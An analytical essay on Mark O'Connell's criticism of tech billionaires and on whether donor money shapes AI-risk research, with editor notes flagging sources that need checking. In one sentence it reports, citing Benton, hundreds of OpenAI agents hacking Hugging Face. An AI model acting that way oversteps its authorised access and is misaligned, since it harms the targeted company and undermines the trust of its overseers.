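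The remark is good evidence of Thiel's politics, but it doesn't show why he bought the land. Writers have become surer about his motive than the evidence allows. O'Connell spoke carefully to RNZ of Thiel's "apparent apocalyptic compound", while Tribune's *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020) said Thiel was searching for a "bunker mansion". In The Irish Times' *Peter Thiel, big tech’s chief conspiracy theorist* (2025), O'Connell stated as fact that Thiel had bought the property to build a compound where he could "weather the coming apocalypse".

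Thiel's company, Second Star, asked permission to build a luxury lodge. The plans had room for 30 guests and 30 staff, with 11 guest units, an owner's residence and a meditation building, according to RNZ's *US billionaire Peter Thiel ‘abandons’ Lake Wānaka lodge build* (2024). The lodge would have stretched about 190 metres along the lakefront, according to the judge's account in The Wānaka App, and it would have been near a public walking track, which would have made it a conspicuous hideout. A lodge with its own staff could still serve as a refuge in an emergency, so the plans don't rule out O'Connell's explanation, but they look much more like plans for an expensive holiday resort.

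A Queenstown Lakes District Council panel refused Second Star consent in 2022, and the Environment Court rejected the company's appeal. Judge Prudence Steven found that the proposed trees would not adequately screen the buildings from the track or protect an outstanding natural landscape. The company did not appeal to the High Court, and by July 2024 Thiel appeared to have abandoned the plan.

The court later ordered Second Star and the council to pay $44,199 each towards the costs of the Longview Environmental Trust, which had opposed the lodge. The Otago Daily Times' *Luxury lodge will cost ratepayers* reported that Steven called the appeal "unmeritorious" and criticised the council for lacking neutrality. Thiel's wealth had helped him become a citizen, but it didn't overcome the trust's opposition or the local planning rules.

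There is better evidence that some rich people do plan this way, though it is mostly anonymous. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, retells how the writer Douglas Rushkoff met a group of very wealthy men, whom he did not name, who were worried about an unspecified disaster they called "the event". They asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska would be safer, and whether a shelter should have its own air supply. An interest in New Zealand is not enough to show that someone is making such plans. The German broadcaster DW observed that Larry Page's dealings with the country "may have nothing to do with apocalypse survival planning".

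Thiel's behaviour since then looks less like withdrawal than O'Connell's account of the New Zealand land would suggest. He put $15 million into JD Vance's 2022 campaign for the US Senate. In his 2025 column, O'Connell describes Thiel as close to the centre of American power, partly through Palantir, a data company whose early backers and clients included the CIA. O'Connell concludes that the interests of the state and of wealthy elites have become aligned, and that Thiel is central to that alignment. This criticism is stronger than the one about New Zealand because it rests on contracts and donations rather than a guess about why Thiel bought a farm there.

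### Mars

O'Connell treats the settlement of Mars as another escape. For *Notes from an Apocalypse*, he attended a Mars Society conference in Pasadena. Outside's *Notes from an Apocalypse book review* describes what people discussed there as a "planet B" for the few who could afford it. Musk, the best-known advocate of settlement, presents it as a way to save the species. The first settlers would live in sealed shelters and depend on supplies from Earth, so a billionaire would be safer and more comfortable staying at home.

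O'Connell doubts that Musk will ever go to Mars. In *Elon Musk makes being a billionaire plutocrat look profoundly uncool* (2024), he predicted that Musk would die on Earth, still "a forum moderator to the marrow of his bones". A few months later, he took the appeal of Mars more seriously. In *It’s degrading to have to take anything Elon Musk says seriously* (2025), also in The Irish Times, he conceded that Musk, Jeff Bezos and Altman are the people "invoking a positive vision of the future", though this made him uncomfortable.

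Neither Mars nor a lodge in New Zealand would offer much protection from the disaster Soares fears. A superintelligence that sought the planet's resources would eventually seek New Zealand's, and it could build rockets to reach Mars. Rich people would therefore have the same interest as everyone else in preventing this disaster, even if they might hope to sit out a pandemic or a war.

### Who owns AI

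Since 2024, O'Connell's columns have focused less on immortality and more on who controls AI. He had raised the subject in 2017, when he told The Millions that AI would "displace huge numbers of workers", and by 2025 he had AI products and companies to write about.

O'Connell (2025), in *There's nothing magical or airy about artificial intelligence*, used the data centres around Dublin as his example. They consumed 21% of Ireland's electricity and were on course to consume a third by the end of the decade, yet employed only about 16,000 people. He argued that most of the wealth went elsewhere. He wrote that AI's benefit to humanity "may turn out to be negligible", but that it was extraordinarily profitable for those who controlled it.

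O'Connell makes a fair case that Ireland was getting a poor bargain by comparing electricity with jobs, though he leaves out the tax that technology companies pay there. His claim that ChatGPT uses three litres of water for every hundred words is much weaker. In 2025, Google estimated that a typical text request to its own AI used about a quarter of a millilitre. The two figures cover different systems and may count different things, but that could hardly explain a roughly 12,000-fold gap.

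His opinion of the technology has changed. The Irish Times summarised one of his columns from June 2025 by saying that ChatGPT was so unreliable as to be "effectively worse than useless". In *Sam Altman's AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* (The Irish Times, 2026), he wrote that he was not an AI sceptic and that the technology was obviously transformative, although he expected its profound effects to take 10, 20 or 30 years. He thought fears for the entire employment economy were overblown, but he doubted that people like Altman should control AI and "its economic dividends".

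Altman had prompted the column by defending the energy that AI consumes. He said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, including about twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He added that AI had probably caught up with people in the energy needed to answer a question. O'Connell thought this revealed a belief that people are an inefficient use of resources, and he asked what the point of allocating resources to people would be if AI is more efficient.

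Altman did not draw that conclusion, and comparing energy use doesn't imply it. But O'Connell's economic worry doesn't depend on what Altman believes, or on whether anyone in Silicon Valley despises people. Most people get their income from work, and if a machine does the same work for less, employers have a reason to buy the machine.

O'Connell read Musk just as harshly in *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (The Irish Times, 2025). Musk had written that humanity increasingly appeared to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer before the main system takes over. O'Connell saw contempt for humanity in this remark. Yet Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear, and he could predict that machines will replace people without wanting them to.

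Some people do wish it. O'Connell quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier, who met young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto. They thought it unethical to have a "bio baby" because a parent would be loyal to the child rather than to the AI of the future. O'Connell says such ideas were niche when he researched his first book in 2014 and 2015, but Lanier now finds them common in his circles. If these people got their way, no human would benefit, including the shareholders.

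Defenders of the industry can reply that AI, unlike a private island, keeps getting cheaper. Lower prices let ordinary people use a technology that only large companies could once afford, which counts against the idea that the rich will keep its abilities to themselves. But lower prices don't show who receives the profits. Web search is free to use, and it made Google's founders billionaires. If prices fall because many companies compete, the owners' profits should shrink too, but if they fall because one company finds a cheaper method, its profits may grow. Lower prices are also bad for people whose jobs AI can do, because they have to compete with those prices.

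<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: this section does not tell the February 2018 Guardian essay. The research note on S11 (the Pulitzer Center copy) records that the tool refused the Guardian page as "not to be used", said not to seek it elsewhere, and asks for a check before use. I saw no sign that anyone had cleared it, so I took nothing from S11. The Altman and Thiel plan, the four propositions from The Sovereign Individual, Khylee Quince's objection, the estate agents and the hay barn are therefore missing, and can go in if you clear the source. S13 and S17 carried the short name "Scaruffi", which does not match those pages, so I named them Penguin Random House and RNZ. The figures on HIV drugs, dialysis, child deaths, the September 11 toll and Google's water use, and Parfit's example, come from general knowledge rather than the supplied pages and need a source check. -->

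## Does the money explain the research?

Max Read, who reviewed *To Be a Machine* in the February 2017 issue of VICE, enjoyed O'Connell's portraits but wanted to hear more about who was paying. He complained that Musk and Thiel come up often in the book, yet O'Connell treats each of them as little more than a "quiet, behind-the-scenes moneyman". People have always feared death, but Read argued that "the arrangement of capital" behind this attempt to defeat it was new, and he wanted to know what philosophy and politics had drawn the two men in.

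That describes the book accurately, though O'Connell could reply that he set out to portray the believers, not their backers. Investigating the donors would have meant studying tax filings more than taking road trips. But capitalism was part of what drew him to the subject, so Read was only asking him to pursue his own interest further.

Read doesn't quite blame the donors, either. He mocks the prophets of AI catastrophe for convincing "the rich and silly" to pay for preventing an unlikely apocalypse, so in his account the researchers talked the donors into it. He thought many of the book's characters sounded like salesmen. He also quotes de Grey saying "every week" when making the comparison with September 11, so that error was not O'Connell's.

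### Three claims about donors

The claim that money explains AI-risk research could mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that donors made the field possible, that they chose its questions, or that the research serves their interests.

Budgets would show whether donors made the field possible. If a few rich people paid most of the salaries and nobody else was willing to, there would have been little research without them. O'Connell comes close to saying this about Thiel, though he was referring to nearly all the technologies in his book, not AI-risk research specifically.

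It is harder to show that donors chose the research questions. Good evidence would be conditions attached to grants, researchers who changed topic when a donor arrived, or promising projects that no donor would fund. O'Connell doesn't claim that they did, and he attributes the researchers' fears to their temperament and their work with computers rather than to who paid them.

If research serves its donors' interests, it should keep reaching conclusions that help them and avoid ones that would cost them money. O'Connell sees a profit motive in Thiel's support for the technologies generally, but about AI risk he suggests only that the idea flatters technologists.

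### Whether the field needed them

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, has the best figures for the years after O'Connell's book. Funding for AI-safety research backed by effective altruists passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Hao attributes much of the increase to two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The FTX Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022 alone.

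Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, his fund dissolved, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. But in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. MIRI also outlasted Thiel's support. The field needed rich donors to reach its present size, but it doesn't seem to have depended on any particular one.

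### Who chose the questions

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, complained that effective altruism was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole. Ahmed and colleagues describe how that could happen without anyone giving orders. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career in AI risk, takes a job at a technology company and spends her evenings reading papers on the community's web forums. The community also runs forecasting projects and prize competitions. Prizes are probably the clearest case of funders choosing research questions, because each competition needs a question set in advance.

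According to Hao's chapter, Open Philanthropy also chose its AI-safety grants using effective altruism's test for a good cause, which asks whether a problem is large, solvable and neglected. But philosophers had devised that test before Moskovitz's money arrived. Bankman-Fried said that one of them, William MacAskill, persuaded him over lunch to get rich and give the money away. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that OpenAI began in a similar way, when people who already believed that machines would soon surpass humans persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to do something about it.

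The donors could still have influenced the field a great deal without changing anyone's mind. If a funder pays only people who already agree with him, those people can afford to work on the subject full-time and others can't, and after ten years the field will largely reflect his views.

One way to test whether the money explains the research is to ask people who never depended on that money. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Alexander also points to the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and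 Yoshua Bengio, who don't run AI companies, now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who does run one, isn't worried.

This is good evidence that the fear doesn't depend on who pays. It is weaker evidence about the agenda, because a researcher could share the fear and still think donors had funded the wrong projects. Some of the academics may also have picked up the idea from the donors' forums and prizes.

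### Becker, Gebru and Torres

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, gives the most developed version of the critique since O'Connell in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he argues that technology billionaires have found an ideology that convinces them of "a happy alignment between their own interests and the interests of humanity". His best example is Altman's proposal to build a superintelligence and then ask it how to solve climate change. On that reasoning, the company's product would remedy the carbon emitted in building it.

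Becker's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He told Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that Yudkowsky was "operating in good faith" and that Kurzweil was deluded but no charlatan. He thinks Jeff Bezos, who has talked about colonising space since high school, probably means it. He argues that powerful people always find a story that justifies their power, and he compares Silicon Valley's with the divine right of kings. According to Publishers Weekly, part of Becker's book charges that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, gives lucrative ventures an "unearned moral veneer".

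This is a better argument than an accusation of fraud, because proving that the believers are sincere doesn't refute it. But it applies much better to the people who build AI than to those who want to stop them. The belief that superintelligence will save the world is convenient for Altman, but it isn't obvious what a billionaire gains from believing that it will kill everyone, unless he also believes that his own company can prevent it.

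In *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, Del Río Rodríguez objects that Becker's chapter on effective altruism hardly mentions the malaria nets the movement has paid for, or that two of its leading philosophers give away large shares of their incomes, up to half in one case. That is a fair complaint about the portrait of the philosophers, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the billionaires.

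Becker's confidence about the technology looks less justified now. In April 2025 he told Hendrix that AI matching human abilities would not arrive within four years in any meaningful sense. By September 2026, Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, could point to hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking another company, Hugging Face. He thought that agents smarter than any living person might be only a couple of years away (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Becker could be right about the billionaires' motives and wrong about the technology, but he relies on both claims when he dismisses the danger.

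Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres start from a different question, described in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They ask how AI with general, human-like abilities became a dominant goal of the field. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace back to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse both lead people to build the technology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper lists the current and former billionaires involved, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to the summary, they have together contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to the TESCREAL bundle.

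Very little of that can have gone to AI-risk research. At $100 million a year, the field would take a century to spend $10 billion. The total therefore doesn't show who paid for the warnings. The list also combines Andreessen, who opposes restraints on AI, with Tallinn, who has spent years paying for research into its dangers. Gebru and Torres explain well why the two camps share a vocabulary and a history, and Hao agrees that they preach "from the same bible". But donors who pay to slow AI down want something different from donors who pay to speed it up, and no one can tell from a label covering both which of them a piece of research serves.

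### What the early donors did next

Thiel went from funding AI-risk research to denouncing it. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, discusses Thiel's June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Thiel argued that progress had stalled since the 1970s because Western countries had put peace and safety first. He told Douthat that he expects a real Antichrist, who today was "far more likely to be Greta Thunberg" than a mad scientist and would take power by talking constantly about existential risk. That autumn he gave private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. In recordings that The Washington Post obtained, he named Yudkowsky alongside Thunberg as the kind of person he had in mind.

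If Thiel supported Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to get research that would serve his interests, he chose badly. More likely, he wanted superintelligence, which MIRI at first hoped to build. His support ended after MIRI turned to warning people about its dangers.

Heer makes more of the moment when Douthat asked whether the human race should endure and Thiel hesitated before answering yes. Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the species, but a pause in an interview is weak evidence of what Thiel thinks, let alone what other billionaires think.

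Musk still feared AI but started an AI company anyway. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Earlier that month he had registered his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. His $10 million donation to the institute can't have been meant to help a company he founded eight years later. But Bengio observes that each American company thinks it must win the race because it alone would use the technology morally, which is close to the heroism O'Connell suspected.

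By contrast, MIRI's own researchers published a draft international agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of AI training runs, track advanced chips and ban research towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, so AI companies would still have something to sell, but their investors put in money expecting far more than that.

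Alexander describes a popular theory that companies talk about danger to win regulations that only they can meet. That could explain support for a licensing scheme, but it can't explain a treaty that would stop the leading companies along with everyone else. MIRI's proposal for such a treaty is strong evidence against the claim that AI-risk research always serves technology wealth, though MIRI is one small organisation and much of the field now works elsewhere.

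### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Moskovitz and Tuna's money still matters a great deal. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced about $40 million in grants for technical research on AI safety, to be awarded over five months. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that researchers in a field with so few funders will come to think as the funders do. The post also names some counterweights, including new government institutes and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan.

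Governments have begun to spend comparable sums. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. That is more than the whole field received in a typical year before 2021, although the money may have to last several years and some of it will pay for building AI. Governments have their own interests, including having an AI industry, but these differ from those of Thiel or Musk.

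The companies' spending on safety research is the hardest to measure, because they rarely separate it from the rest of their research budgets. Their outside gifts are easier to see. Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of the British fund, and OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's non-profit parent has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, with no fixed share for research on catastrophic risk. The parent's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI.

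The private donors also have ties to the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, so both were funding research into the dangers of AI while owning part of a company that builds it. That doesn't show that either man interfered with the research. But O'Connell tended to blur the distinction between gifts and investments in 2017, and it has since become unclear in practice.

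### Working for the companies

O'Connell wondered why rich technologists gave money to people who feared what technology would do. AI companies now employ many of those people. A donor who dislikes a finding can stop giving, but an employer can also decide which projects get staff and computing power, what the researchers may publish, and whether to release a model that worries them.

The pay also creates a conflict of interest, since many employees hold shares that gain value as the company advances. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He deserves credit for that, but most people would consider that much money a good reason to keep quiet.

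Safety research can also help the company that pays for it, even when everyone involved is sincere. Hao writes that several of the methods behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. The method makes a model better behaved and much easier to sell, so the research served its funder's interests more clearly than in any case O'Connell described. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers felt the company had turned their work against its purpose.

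Companies also affect what outsiders can study. Farrell notes that they have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced models can do. He cites a finding that papers from Google DeepMind receive more citations than those from the four most influential universities combined.

Bengio's essay of October 2026 asks safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. He writes as someone who for years believed what he needed to to keep doing work he loved. He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with getting the next model out. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who thought the race would happen whatever they did. Benton blames competition, which he says pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind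 would hurt it too much. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, which he tells readers needs people like them, but that doesn't make him wrong about the companies.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), published eleven months before Bengio's appeal, explains his own decision to join an AI company. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI, and he went to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. The case for a move like his is that somebody will do the job anyway, and it's better done by someone who has spent years thinking about how AI could go wrong.

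People who stay at AI companies can still speak out. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, important staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Resigning can also have an effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after the resignation, which grew when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

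Whether people should stay at a company depends on whether they can change what it does, and the history of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not encouraging. Alexander shows that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology, so he can't have invented the worry to sell a product. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's side usually lost such arguments. He left and co-founded Anthropic to take the risks more seriously, but Benton, who worked on safety there, says it faces the same competitive pressure as other AI companies.

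<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: these points come from general knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need a source check: Thiel's remark on existential risk to Douthat and his Antichrist lectures (The Washington Post); Musk's 2023 letter and xAI; MIRI's draft agreement; the Open Philanthropy, UK, OpenAI and OpenAI Foundation sums; Tallinn's and Moskovitz's Anthropic stakes. S15 carried the short name "RTÉ", which does not match the page, so I named the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. S4 quotes de Grey himself saying "every week", so the passage in "Who would benefit" that blames O'Connell for the slip needs correcting. -->
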